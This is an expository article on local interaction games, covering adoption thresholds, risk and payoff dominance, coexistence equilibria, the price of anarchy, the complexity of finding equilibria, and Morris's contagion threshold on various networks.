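# Local interaction games on social networks

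## The basic model of players, links and payoffs

A local interaction game is a game-theoretic model of a population in which each person interacts with only a few others. The players are the vertices of a graph, and two players interact if a link joins them. Each player chooses one action, uses it against every neighbour, and earns the sum of the resulting payoffs. Economists and computer scientists use the model to study how technologies, customs and opinions spread through social networks, and it shares its mathematics with a model of magnetism that physicists have studied since the 1920s. Most of the research is about which of two competing actions a population will settle on, and how long any change takes.

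Whether the local version fits depends on the case. In *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, Weidenholzer (2010) contrasts merchants, who care about the whole distribution of bids and asks but not about who made them, with someone choosing a text editor, who cares mostly about what close colleagues use. Communication software is an even clearer case of local interaction. Sundararajan noted that a typical user of AOL's Instant Messenger wants to talk to only a very small fraction of its potential users.

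### One action for all neighbours

*Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2012) uses a general definition in which every link has its own two-player game, called the edge game. The games on two links may differ, but a player must have the same list of actions in all of them. Each edge game must also have a potential function, a single function of the two players' actions that tracks what either player gains by changing action alone. Most of the literature puts the same game on every link. *Contagion* (Morris, 2000) does so for an infinite population in which no player has more than some fixed number of neighbours. The population is infinite for convenience, and similar results hold for large finite populations.

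Morris also makes a more important assumption, that links run both ways. If one player cares what another does, the other must care in return, so the model doesn't cover a singer whose fans copy her clothes but who doesn't care what they wear. Some versions also give each link a weight. Young (2010), in *The Dynamics of Social Innovation*, interprets the weight as the influence two people have on each other, which may be larger if they live close together.

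The graph matters because each player must choose one action for all neighbours. If players could choose a separate action for each neighbour, the game would split into independent two-player games, one per link. Under the single-action rule, a player with one neighbour on A and another on B cannot match both. That player's choice affects the neighbours' payoffs and may lead one of them to switch. The switch then affects that neighbour's other neighbours, so players who are not linked can still influence each other.

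The single-action rule is easier to justify for norms than for technologies. *Contagion* (Morris, 1997), an earlier version of the paper, suggested reading the action as a norm of behaviour that a person cannot change at will. But plenty of people keep two messaging apps on one phone. *The role of compatibility in the diffusion of technologies in social networks* (Mahdian, 2007), a talk abstract, lists operating systems, instant messengers and document formats as technologies that people can combine with some difficulty. *The role of compatibility in the diffusion of technologies through social networks* (Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2007) lets players adopt both technologies at an extra cost, and finds that in some cases one technology survives the arrival of another only if that cost lies in a narrow middle range. The single-action rule is therefore an approximation for the case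 where the cost of using both is too high to be worthwhile.

### The adoption threshold

Let A be a new action and B the established one. The payoffs to a player from one link are:

| | Neighbour plays A | Neighbour plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays A** | a | c |
| **Player plays B** | d | b |

With a > d and b > c, this is a coordination game, meaning that a player gets a higher payoff by matching the neighbour's action, whichever it is.

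Now take a player with k neighbours, a share x of whom play A. Playing A earns k[xa + (1 − x)c] and playing B earns k[xd + (1 − x)b]. The k cancels, and A does at least as well as B when

x(a − d) ≥ (1 − x)(b − c).

The left side measures what the player would lose by failing to match the neighbours on A, and the right side what the player would lose by failing to match those on B. Solving for x gives x ≥ q, where

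q = (b − c) / ((a − d) + (b − c)).

This q is the adoption threshold, the share of neighbours playing A at which a player is indifferent between the two actions. Because q does not depend on k, a person with four contacts and a person with four hundred have the same threshold, although the second needs a hundred times as many adopting neighbours before switching.

*Cascading Behavior in Networks* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2010) uses the simpler matrix in which mismatched players earn nothing (c = d = 0), so q = b/(a + b). With a = 3 and b = 2, a player switches to A once two fifths of their neighbours have. If the producer of A improves it slightly, raising a to 4, one third is enough.

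It is often handier to start from how much better A is. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, define the payoff gain as

α = ((a − d) − (b − c)) / (b − c),

which rearranges to a − d = (1 + α)(b − c). Put that into the formula for q and the factor b − c cancels from top and bottom, leaving q = 1/(2 + α). In the pure coordination game, where two players on A earn 1 + α each, two on B earn 1 each and a mismatched pair earns nothing, α is literally the extra payoff from the innovation. An innovation no better than the old way has α = 0 and a threshold of one half. One that is twice as good (α = 1) has a threshold of one third. To bring the threshold down to one tenth takes α = 8, a ninefold improvement, so large gains in quality buy rather modest reductions in the number of adopters a player needs to see.

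### Risk dominance and payoff dominance

Only the differences a − d and b − c enter q. Morris uses this fact to replace every such matrix by one that pays 1 − q for matching on A, q for matching on B and zero otherwise. For predicting choices nothing is lost. For judging whether the outcome is any good, quite a lot is, as this matrix shows:

| | Neighbour plays A | Neighbour plays B |
|---|---|---|
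| **Player plays A** | 3 | 2 |
| **Player plays B** | 0 | 4 |

A is the risk-dominant action, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's term for the better reply to a neighbour who plays each action with probability one half. A earns 2.5 on average against such a neighbour, while B earns 2. Everyone playing B is the payoff-dominant convention, because each player then earns 4 per link, compared with 3 if everyone plays A. Weidenholzer gives the general condition for A to be risk-dominant and B payoff-dominant: a − d > b − c and b > a. In this example, 3 > 2 and 4 > 3.

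The threshold in this game is 2/(3 + 2) = 2/5, the same as in Easley and Kleinberg's game with payoffs of 3 and 2. Players who follow the threshold rule therefore make the same choices in both games, on any network and from any starting point. But a complete switch from B to A raises everyone's payoff per link from 2 to 3 in Easley and Kleinberg's game, while it lowers it from 4 to 3 in this one.

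A is risk-dominant exactly when q is below one half, or equivalently when α is positive. The name "payoff gain" can mislead outside the pure coordination game because, as Kreindler and Young note, the risk-dominant outcome may not be the better one for everybody. Games where it is not are like a stag hunt, which *Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013) describes as having one efficient but risky equilibrium and another that is safe but inefficient. In the matrix above, B is the risky choice because it yields either 4 or 0, while A always yields at least 2.

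### Best responses, equilibria and conventions

A best response is the action that pays a player most given what the neighbours are doing now. In a two-action coordination game, it is A if the share of neighbours playing A is above q, and B if the share is below q. At exactly q the player is indifferent. Morris breaks the tie in favour of the new action, as do Easley and Kleinberg. *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (Blume, 1993) considers only payoffs for which ties never arise. The rule is short-sighted because the player reacts to the neighbours' present behaviour without forecasting what they will do next.

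In a Nash equilibrium, every player's action is a best response to their neighbours' actions, so no player can gain by changing alone. A convention is a state in which every player uses the same action. Both conventions are Nash equilibria on any graph in which everyone has at least one neighbour. If all of a player's neighbours use B, the share using A is zero, which is below q however large the payoff from coordinating on A, so B is the best response. The same argument shows that A is the best response when all neighbours use A.

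Classical game theory has many refinements, which are extra conditions meant to discard implausible equilibria. But as Weidenholzer points out, none of them can discard a strict equilibrium, one in which each player would lose by deviating. Both conventions are strict, so predicting which one a population will reach requires an account of how players revise their actions over time.

Consider a player with five contacts who must choose between two incompatible messaging services, an established one (B) and a newcomer (A). Each contact on the same service is worth 1 if the service is B and 1 + α if it is A. A contact on the other service is worth nothing. The player's total payoffs are:

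| Contacts on A | Payoff from B | Payoff from A, α = 0.25 | Payoff from A, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.75 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 6.25 | 10 |

When the newcomer is 25 per cent better, the threshold is 1/2.25, or about 0.44. Two adopters among five contacts fall just short of it, so the player waits for a third. When the newcomer is twice as good, the threshold is one third and two adopters are enough. With only five contacts, the number of adopters needed changes in whole steps. The player needs two at α = 0.5 and still needs two at α = 2.9, so most improvements in that range would not change this person's behaviour. A single adopter is enough only once α reaches 3, when the newcomer is four times as good. If no contact uses A, the player does not switch at any α.

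That last result depends on the player deciding alone. Reich (2026), in *The Architecture of Social Networks and the Diffusion of Innovations*, starts from Morris's model, which she treats as standard, and adds groups who can decide together. Friends do agree to move to a messaging app, and sanitation campaigns now bring neighbours together so that each will commit to a latrine. Suppose everybody uses messaging app B, α = 1, and four friends are all in contact with one another and have two other contacts each. Each friend earns 5. Anyone who left alone would earn zero, but if all four left together, each would earn 3 × 2 = 6. The basic model doesn't allow this joint move, so it probably overstates how stuck small groups of close friends are.

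### What the two actions can stand for

In the messaging example, A is an innovation and the payoffs come from compatibility. Young applies the same matrix to a social norm. Let B be the custom of sealing a deal with a conversation and a handshake, and A the custom of requiring a written agreement with a witness. If one side insists on a written agreement and the other thinks a handshake is proper, neither gains from the deal. If both want a written agreement, they earn 1 + α, where α is the added benefit of having one. The model also fits opinions, though somewhat loosely. Easley and Kleinberg suggest that people find it easier to get along with those who share their beliefs, so someone may hold the same political views as their friends even if those views are in a national minority. Later models of opinion also reduce a person's payoff for departing from their private beliefs.

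In some models, the old action pays the same whatever the neighbours do. Reich fixes the payoff from the status quo at zero, which suits her example of protest, since somebody who stays at home gains nothing in particular from others staying at home. In the matrix this means d = b, and the threshold rule still applies.

Behaviour can also spread from neighbour to neighbour without a coordination game. Easley and Kleinberg separate direct benefits, where copying others is useful because it makes one compatible with them, from informational effects, where others' choices are evidence about what works. The telephone, the fax machine and e-mail spread largely through direct benefits. Their main examples of informational effects are two classic mid-twentieth-century studies, of Iowa farmers adopting hybrid seed corn and of American doctors starting to prescribe tetracycline. Most of the farmers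 first heard of the seed from salesmen, but their neighbours' experience persuaded them to try it.

Kreindler and Young list hybrid seed and medical drugs among the innovations their model might describe. That seems a stretch if one takes the payoffs literally, because a seed grows much the same whether or not the next farm has sown it. They also allow another reading, in which the researcher estimates directly from data how the chance of adoption rises with the share of neighbours who have adopted. The mathematics of diffusion still applies on that reading, but α can no longer be read directly as the benefit of the innovation.

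### Origins of the model

Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, names Thomas Schelling's 1971 analysis of segregation in housing markets as the forerunner of local interaction models, because each household in it competes directly with only a few others. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a threshold model of collective behaviour in 1978. Game theorists took up the subject in the early 1990s, when several of them were adding random errors to models of how populations learn to play. In 1993, Blume worked out the long-run behaviour of players who interact only with neighbours. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, compared small neighbourhoods with uniform matching, in which any player may meet any other. Both set-ups eventually favour the risk-dominant action. But in a large population with uniform matching, history largely determines play over any finite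 horizon, whereas in small neighbourhoods the tendency towards the risk-dominant action can plausibly determine the outcome.

These early papers placed players on lines, circles and grids. Morris doubted that results tied to a particular geometry would reveal which features of a network matter, and worked out conditions for general graphs instead.

Local interaction games are related to older models in physics. Konno and Ioannides (2018), in *Exact Solution of Spatial and Network Logit Games*, trace this connection from Ernst Ising's work of 1925 through Hans Föllmer, who brought random fields into economics in 1974, to Blume. In Ising's model of a magnet, each particle points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours, much as a player in a coordination game does. Montanari and Saberi (2009), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, also use notation from physics,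 writing the new behaviour as +1 and the old as −1, like the two directions of a spin.

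## Which patterns of behaviour are equilibria

Besides the two conventions, many networks have equilibria in which some players use A and the rest use B. A population that reaches such a state may stay there even if one action is better for everyone. These states are easier to find with a single quantity that rises whenever a player's own payoff rises.

### A potential for the whole network

The sum of the potentials of the edge games is a potential function, Φ, for the whole game, as Auletta and colleagues note. When one player alone changes action, Φ rises by exactly what that player gains. This is because the change affects only the games on that player's own links, and the potential of each of those games rises by what the player gains in it.

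In a coordination game, the edge potential is a − d when both players use A, b − c when both use B, and zero when they differ. A player who switches from B to A gains a − d on each link to an A-player and loses b − c on each link to a B-player, and the edge potentials change by the same amounts. For the whole network,

Φ = (a − d) × (number of links between A-players) + (b − c) × (number of links between B-players).

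Some papers reverse the sign of the potential, so that players lower it as a physical system lowers its energy. *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games* (Penna and Viennot, 2016) studies the game in which either kind of match gives a payoff of 1. The paper's potential is the number of links between players who choose different actions, and it falls by as much as Φ rises.

On a finite network, any state that maximises the potential Φ is an equilibrium, because a player who could still gain by switching would raise Φ further. So there is always a pure equilibrium, meaning one in which no player randomises. If players improve their payoffs one at a time, Φ rises with every move, so they never return to an earlier state. Since there are only finitely many states, they eventually stop at an equilibrium, though not necessarily one that maximises Φ. The argument fails when neighbours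 move at the same time, because two linked players on different actions may both switch to match each other and end up mismatched again.

A rise in Φ makes the population better off if the two players on every link always earn equal payoffs, but it does not always do so in other games. Cai and Daskalakis (2011), in *On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games*, show that half the total payoff is a potential under this condition, because when a player switches, the player's neighbours together gain as much as the player does. The pure coordination game meets the condition, but the earlier matrix with a = 3, b = 4, c = 2 and d = 0 does not. In that matrix A is risk-dominant and B is payoff-dominant. A link between A-players adds 3 to Φ and a link between B-players adds only 2, although B-players earn more from each other. Φ is therefore highest when everybody plays A, while the total payoff is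 highest when everybody plays B. In any coordination game, Φ is highest at the risk-dominant convention.

### When both actions survive

When some players use A and the others use B, the pattern is an equilibrium only if every A-player has at least a share q of their neighbours on A and every B-player has at least a share 1 − q on B. Morris defines a group's cohesion as the smallest share of neighbours that any member has inside the group. The two actions can therefore coexist in equilibrium exactly when the A-players form a group with cohesion at least q and the B-players form one with cohesion at least 1 − q.

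A group's cohesion depends on the member with the smallest share of neighbours inside the group. If people stand in a line and each interacts with the person on either side, a group of a thousand consecutive people has a cohesion of one half, because the person at each end has one of their two neighbours outside the group.

Suppose there are two groups of four friends. Everyone is in contact with the other three members of their group, and a single link joins one person in the first group to one person in the second. The two linked players each have three of their four neighbours inside their own group, and the other six players have all of theirs inside, so both groups have a cohesion of 3/4. If the first group uses A and the second uses B, the conditions are q ≤ 3/4 and 1 − q ≤ 3/4. Coexistence is therefore an equilibrium whenever q lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Since q = 1/(2 + α), the lower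 limit corresponds to α = 2, so an innovation that is three times as good as the old action can fail to spread to the second group even though half the population already uses it.

The potential gives another view of the same obstacle. Let α = 0.5, so that a link between A-players adds 1.5 to Φ and a link between B-players adds 1. Suppose the second group goes over to A one person at a time, beginning with the person on the joining link:

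| Members of the second group on A | Φ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 19.5 |

The first two people to switch would each lose by it, but the third and fourth would gain. Players who switch only when they would gain therefore stay in the first row, even though everyone would be better off in the last row.

In equilibrium, all members of a group play the same action, whatever the value of q. If a fully linked group were split, each A-player would have one fewer neighbour in the group playing A than each B-player, because nobody is their own neighbour. So if the A-players had enough neighbours playing A to stay with A, the B-players would have more than enough to switch. One can check case by case that the link joining the two groups does not make a split stable. The network therefore has four equilibria when q is between 1/4 and 3/4, and only the two conventions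 outside that range.

Jackson and Storms (2017), in *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks*, use patterns like this to define communities. Two people belong to the same community if they behave alike in every equilibrium at a given q. The eight friends form two communities when q is 0.4 but only one when q is 0.2. The boundaries between communities therefore depend on the behaviour in question as well as on who knows whom.

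Morris also proves that an infinite network has a coexistence equilibrium for every q from ξ to 1 − ξ if it has what he calls low neighbour growth. This means that the number of people within n steps of some starting group grows more slowly than exponentially in n, which tends to happen where people's friends are also friends with one another. Here ξ is the network's contagion threshold, the largest q at which A can spread by best responses from a finite group to everyone.

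His proof uses two groups whose members have no reason to change their action, whatever the remaining players do. When q is between the contagion threshold ξ and one half, low neighbour growth guarantees a finite group with cohesion of at least one half, which is enough to sustain A. Because q is no lower than ξ, there is also a separate group with cohesion of at least 1 − q, which is enough to sustain B. The case of q above one half follows by symmetry.

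The range of q that allows coexistence can be wide. On a square grid where each player has four neighbours, ξ is 1/4, so coexistence is possible for q between 1/4 and 3/4. A straight border can separate the two actions, because each player beside it has three neighbours on their own side. Another of Morris's examples is an endless chain of regions in which each person knows everyone in their own region and one person in each of the two adjacent regions. With nine people per region, each player has ten neighbours and ξ is 1/10. A border between two regions can then stop an innovation from spreading even if it is up to nine times as good as the old action.

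No network has a contagion threshold above one half, so under low neighbour growth two equally good actions (q = 1/2) can always coexist. Low neighbour growth is sufficient for coexistence but not necessary. In Morris's hierarchy, each player has m subordinates and one superior. If m is at least 2, the hierarchy grows exponentially, yet one manager's whole branch can use A while everyone else uses B, provided q lies between 1/(m + 1) and m/(m + 1).

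Graph theorists have studied the case q = 1/2 on finite networks under the name of internal partitions. An internal partition splits a graph into two nonempty parts so that everyone has at least as many neighbours in their own part as in the other. *Asymptotically Almost Every 2r-regular Graph has an Internal Partition* (2017) identifies this with Morris's problem of finding cohesive groups. Fully linked networks have no such partition, for the reason given above. Among networks where everyone has exactly three or exactly four neighbours, all but three have one, and the largest exception has six players. *Internal partitions of 5-regular and 8-regular graphs* (2026) proves that a partition exists in any network of at least ten million players where everyone has five neighbours or everyone has eight. The size requirement probably reflects the method of proof more than the networks themselves,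 because Ban and Linial had already shown that twelve players are enough when everyone has six neighbours.

So coexistence seems to be normal when the two actions are equally good and everybody in the network has the same small number of neighbours. These theorems do not cover networks with very uneven numbers of contacts. We also learn little from them about a clearly superior action, which B-players can resist only if they form a more cohesive group.

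### How inefficient an equilibrium can be

Computer scientists use two ratios to measure how far equilibria fall short of the highest possible total payoff. The price of anarchy is the highest possible total payoff divided by the total payoff in the worst equilibrium. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. If the price of stability is 1, some equilibrium achieves the highest possible total payoff, and the only problem is reaching it.

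*Equilibria and Efficiency Loss in Games on Networks* (Davis, Goldman and colleagues, 2011) derives the price of stability and the price of anarchy for pure coordination games, in which mismatched players earn nothing. The price of stability is always 1, because it is an equilibrium for everyone to use the best action, and this gives every player the highest possible payoff. The price of anarchy depends on the network.

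With two actions, their argument for the worst case is short. Take a player in equilibrium who has k neighbours, of whom kA use A and kB use B, and let p be the player's payoff. Since the player could use either action, p is at least (1 + α)kA and also at least kB. So kA is at most p/(1 + α), and kB is at most p. Adding the two gives

k ≤ p(2 + α)/(1 + α), or p ≥ k(1 + α)/(2 + α).

If everybody used A, the player would earn k(1 + α). No equilibrium is therefore worse than the optimum by a factor of more than 2 + α, which equals 1/q.

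A small network reaches this limit when α = 1. It has three players on the left and three on the right, and every player on the left is linked to every player on the right. On each side, one player uses A and two use B. Each A-player matches one neighbour and earns 2. Each B-player matches two neighbours and earns 1 + 1 = 2. Nobody would gain by switching, and the total payoff is 12. If everyone used B the total would be 18, and if everyone used A it would be 36. The price of anarchy on this network is therefore 36/12 = 3. In the single edge game it is only 2, because both players use B in the worst pure equilibrium.

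The mixture is worse than universal use of the old action because so many links join players who cannot match. It reproduces, with fixed choices, the mixed equilibrium of the edge game, in which each of the two players uses A with probability 1/3. Davis and colleagues prove that, for any symmetric two-player game, a large enough network of this two-sided kind has a pure equilibrium in which the share of players using each action equals that action's probability in a mixed equilibrium.

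Every player in the worst-case example is exactly indifferent between A and B. If one B-player on the left tried A, all three players on the right would strictly prefer A. On any network, a state can reach the limit exactly only if players are indifferent in this way, so a small disturbance could easily upset it. Larger networks can come close to the limit without ties if A-players have slightly more than a share q of their neighbours on A and B-players have slightly less.

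The price of anarchy on the worst network rises with the number of actions. If k actions give payoffs v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ vₖ for a match, Davis and colleagues find that it is vₖ(1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/vₖ), compared with vₖ/v₁ on a single link. For example, if five messaging services are equally good, two people lose nothing whichever one they settle on, but in the worst network equilibrium each person can reach only a fifth of their contacts. In general, the worst-network value is at least vₖ/v₁ + k − 1 and at most k(vₖ/v₁).

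Partial compatibility reduces the loss. Chen and Wu (2014), in *Price of Anarchy of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, let mismatched players earn an amount g between zero and the payoff for matching on B. With that payoff set to 1, their formula for the price of anarchy is

(1 + α)(2 + α − 2g)/(1 + α − g²).

For an innovation twice as good as the old action, the figure is 3 with no compatibility, about 2.3 when g is one half, and 2 when g is 1. Full compatibility thus lowers it to its value in the single edge game, where the worst outcome is that everyone stays with B.

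### How hard equilibria are to find

If matching always pays and all links carry the same game, an equilibrium is easy to find, since everybody can use A. With two actions, players who improve their payoffs one at a time also reach an equilibrium from any starting point, and the potential Φ limits how many moves they need. Φ depends only on the number of links between A-players and the number between B-players. In a network with m links, there are at most (m + 1)(m + 2)/2 combinations of these two counts, and Φ rises at every move, so the number of moves is smaller than that. Dyer and Mohanaraj (2011), in *Pairwise Interaction Games*, prove a polynomial limit for any fixed number of actions, provided the payoff matrix is symmetrisable, which roughly means that it can be made symmetric without changing anybody's best responses.

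Finding a pure equilibrium becomes much harder when payoffs differ from link to link. Cai and Daskalakis show that the problem is then PLS-complete. PLS (polynomial local search) is the class of problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve. Checking a single change is quick, but reaching such a solution may take an enormous number of improvements. A fast method for any PLS-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Penna and Viennot remark that one can hardly expect players following a simple rule to do much better than the best central procedure.

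This result is less relevant to conventions than its wording suggests, because Cai and Daskalakis call an edge game a coordination game whenever the two players earn equal payoffs, even if both prefer to differ. Their proof relies on such games. Each link has a weight, which both players earn if they choose different actions. The potential is then the total weight of the links between players who choose different actions, and an equilibrium is a division of the players in which nobody can raise that total by switching actions alone. Finding one is the local version of max-cut, a standard hard problem. If every edge game instead rewards matching on A, everyone using A is an obvious equilibrium, however much the weights vary.

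The difficulty of finding an equilibrium also depends on how many neighbours each player has. Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy (2026), in *Exponential Local Search in Bounded-Occurrence MAX-CSP*, summarise the known results for local max-cut. If nobody has more than three neighbours, the number of improving moves grows at most with the square of the number of players. With up to four neighbours, there are starting points from which every sequence of improving moves is exponentially long. The problem is PLS-complete with up to five neighbours, but it is still open whether this holds with up to four.

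Heimann and colleagues also show that improvement can be slow even when an equilibrium is easy to compute. Their players stand in a line, so each has at most two neighbours, and each chooses among five actions. For every n, they construct payoffs for 2n + 1 players and a starting state from which there is only one improving move at each step, and the players make 2ⁿ⁺³ − 7 moves before they stop. For 41 players, this is 8,388,601 moves. A central planner could find the best state quickly by working along the line. With two actions, the number of moves on a line or a circle is at most quadratic in the number of players, whatever the payoffs.

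Such examples need very finely tuned payoffs. In the game with 41 players, some payoffs are around 10⁴³, while each move gains exactly 1. Smoothed analysis can test whether the slowness would survive a little noise. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it to explain why a standard optimisation method is fast in practice. An adversary chooses the payoffs, a small independent random disturbance is then added to each, and the question is how long the process usually takes.

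*Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games* (Boodaghians, Kulkarni and Mehta, 2018) answers this for a fixed number of actions. If everybody is linked to everybody else, the number of moves is polynomial with high probability. On an arbitrary network, the upper bound is quasi-polynomial, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search* (2022) shows that the average number of moves is polynomial on any network where the number of neighbours is bounded or grows no faster than the logarithm of the population. This includes the line studied by Heimann and colleagues.

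The worst cases may also matter little for people, who may not bother to switch for a tiny gain. Cai and Daskalakis show that if players move only when they gain at least ε, the number of moves is at most proportional to n × D × U/ε, where n is the number of players, D the largest number of neighbours and U the largest absolute payoff on a link. With ordinary payoffs and a reasonable ε, the players quickly reach an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody could gain as much as ε by switching.

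### Games without a potential

If the edge games need not have potentials, the network game is a polymatrix game and may not have a pure equilibrium. The simplest example is rock–paper–scissors on a single link, where the loser always wants to change. Davis and colleagues point out that the same game on a triangle does have a pure equilibrium, in which each player uses a different action, beats one neighbour and loses to the other.

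Conversely, an edge game may have a pure equilibrium that disappears when people play it on a network. This cannot happen if the network is bipartite, meaning that the players fall into two sides with links only between them. Each side can then take one role in the edge game's equilibrium. For every network that is not bipartite, Davis and colleagues construct an edge game that has a pure equilibrium on a single link but none on the network. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists can also be hard. Dyer and Mohanaraj prove that this problem is NP-complete when the edge games are zero-sum, so that one player's gain is the other's loss.

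John Nash's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium in every finite game. If all links carry the same symmetric game, a mixed equilibrium is easy to find, because everyone can use the probabilities from a symmetric equilibrium of the edge game. When the edge games differ, finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems in which a parity argument guarantees a solution. Each problem describes a collection of paths and gives one endpoint, and since every path has two ends, there must be another endpoint, which is a solution. Following the path from the known endpoint leads to it, but the path may be exponentially long. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) cites a proof that the problem stays PPAD-complete with two actions and three neighbours per player, even for approximate equilibria with a fixed margin of error.

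The difficulty of computing an equilibrium comes from combining common interest with conflict. If every link is zero-sum, linear programming finds a mixed equilibrium in polynomial time. If the two players on every link earn equal payoffs, the problem is in both PLS and PPAD, and Cai and Daskalakis think it is probably complete for neither. If a network may contain both kinds of link, the problem is PPAD-complete. This is plausible because any two-player game is the sum of an equal-payoff game, which pays both players the average of their original payoffs, and a zero-sum game, which pays each player their original payoff minus that average.

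Cai and Daskalakis showed that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even when players play equal-payoff games with friends in their own group and zero-sum games with members of rival groups, with only three groups. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) have since proved the same for two groups in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, even for an approximate equilibrium whose margin of error shrinks polynomially with the size of the game.

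## How an action spreads from a few players without error

Suppose everyone uses B until a small group, called the seed, starts using A for some reason outside the game, such as a free trial. The other players revise by best response and never make a mistake. Whether A takes over depends on the adoption threshold q, the shape of the network and who is in the seed.

### Spread on a line and on a grid

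In a simple example, players are arranged on a line, each with two neighbours, and two adjacent players start on A. If q is at most one half, a player switches to A when at least one neighbour plays it. The player on either side of the pair switches in the first period, the next player out on each side switches in the second, and A eventually reaches everyone. If q is above one half, a player switches only when both neighbours play A. The players just outside the pair have only one neighbour on A, so A does not spread.

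Morris uses two players because members of the seed also revise their actions. A lone adopter with B on both sides would go back to B just as the neighbours switched to A. Easley and Kleinberg keep the seed on A permanently, so one player is enough. The difference affects only the size of the seed needed. Morris proves that if A can spread from a finite seed whose members never switch back, it can also spread from a finite, possibly larger, seed whose members can.

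Suppose the seed is a two-by-two block on a square grid where each player has four neighbours. Each player beside the block has one neighbour in it. If q is at most 1/4, all eight of these players switch, then their neighbours do, and A spreads outwards without limit. If q is above 1/4, nobody outside the block switches. A larger finite seed could not spread without limit either, because it fits inside some rectangle, and a player outside a rectangle has at most one neighbour in it.

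Diagonal links make a large difference. Suppose each player on the grid also interacts with the four diagonal neighbours, for eight in all, and the seed is a three-by-three block. The player facing the middle of each side has three neighbours in the block and switches if q is at most 3/8. The players on either side of that player then have three neighbours playing A and switch too, followed by the players at the corners. After three periods, A fills a five-by-five block. Above 3/8, the spread stops at a rectangle again, because no player outside a rectangle has more than three neighbours inside it.

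### The contagion threshold

The contagion threshold is the largest q at which A can spread from some finite seed to everyone in an infinite network, and it depends only on the network. A higher threshold means that A can spread with a smaller advantage. When q is below the threshold, A spreads to everyone from a suitable finite seed regardless of the order in which players revise, as long as they switch only to best responses and keep getting chances to do so.

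These are Morris's values, with the payoff from matching on A that each one requires in the pure coordination game, where matching on B pays 1:

| Network | Contagion threshold | Payoff A needs |
|---|---|---|
| Line, two neighbours | 1/2 | 1 |
| Square grid, four neighbours | 1/4 | 3 |
| Lattice in m dimensions, nearest neighbours only | 1/(2m) | 2m − 1 |
| Square grid, eight neighbours | 3/8 | 1.67 |
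| Square grid, all 24 players within two steps in each direction | 5/12 | 1.4 |
| Chain of regions with m people each | 1/(m + 1) | m |
| Hierarchy with m subordinates each | 1/(m + 1) | m |

Morris warns against concluding from the nearest-neighbour lattices that contagion becomes impossible as interaction gets richer. When diagonal links are included, the threshold never falls below 1/3, however many dimensions there are, and it approaches 1/2 as the neighbourhoods grow wider.

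Easley and Kleinberg prove that no network has a threshold above one half by counting the mixed links, which join an A-player to a B-player. If q is above one half, anyone who switches to A has more neighbours on A than on B. The switch removes a mixed link for each neighbour on A and creates one for each neighbour on B, so the number of mixed links falls. A finite seed starts with finitely many mixed links, so A stops spreading after finitely many switches.

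An action that is not risk-dominant therefore cannot spread from a finite seed on any network. Easley and Kleinberg conclude that a worse technology will not displace a better one already in wide use. This is true in their game, where mismatched players earn nothing, but not in every coordination game. In the earlier matrix, where A is risk-dominant and B is payoff-dominant, A's threshold is 2/5, so on a line A would spread from two players to the whole population and leave everybody worse off. On the grid with eight neighbours, A would not spread this way, because the grid's contagion threshold is 3/8, just below 2/5.

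### Blocking groups and orders of adoption

One of Morris's two exact methods for finding the contagion threshold uses groups that block A. If a group outside the seed has cohesion above 1 − q, its members always have too many neighbours on B to switch. The contagion threshold is the smallest p such that the players left after removing any finite set always include an infinite group with cohesion of at least 1 − p. On the four-neighbour grid, the players above any horizontal line form a group with cohesion 3/4. Such a line can lie beyond any finite seed, so the threshold is at most 1/4.

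The other method uses the order in which players adopt the action. The contagion threshold is also the largest p for which the players can be numbered so that, from some point on, each has at least a share p of their neighbours earlier in the order. The players before that point can serve as the seed, and the rest can then adopt in turn. If nobody has more than M neighbours, numbering the players outwards from a starting point gives each later player at least one earlier neighbour, so the threshold is at least 1/M. For the four-neighbour grid this bound is 1/4, and combining it with the first method shows that the threshold is exactly 1/4. The same two methods work for the regions and the hierarchy.

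The order of adoption also explains why slow neighbour growth helps an action spread. Suppose the players are numbered outwards from a small group and, far from that group, everyone has about the same share of earlier neighbours. If that share were 40 per cent, each layer of players would have one and a half times as many links going outwards as coming in. The number of links between layers would then grow by half at every step, so the population within n steps would grow exponentially. Low neighbour growth rules this out, so the share must be close to one half. In such a network, if the shares of distant players differ by at most δ, the contagion threshold is at least 1/2 − δ.

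Morris's examples show why the result needs both conditions. In the hierarchy, every player below the top has exactly one neighbour in an earlier layer, their superior, but the number of players grows exponentially with the number of layers. The four-neighbour grid grows slowly, but its layers are uneven. The players n steps from a given player form a diamond, and those along its sides have two neighbours closer to that player, while the four at the corners have only one.

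The contagion threshold can also be high when the number of people within n steps grows quickly. In another example, Morris combines a line, on which everybody knows the r nearest people on each side, with a hierarchy in which each person has m subordinates. The number of people within n steps then grows exponentially, but the threshold is at least r/(2r + m + 1), which is about 0.47 when r = 100 and m = 10. Real acquaintance networks may be somewhat like this. Stanley Milgram found in the 1960s that the median distance between two Americans was about five steps. If each person had 500 acquaintances and they did not overlap, three steps would reach 125 million people. If the whole population of 200 million stood in a circle and knew only the nearest 500 people, the median distance would be 200,000 steps. A network can have both short distances and a high contagion threshold if most links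 are local and a few long ones account for the rapid growth.

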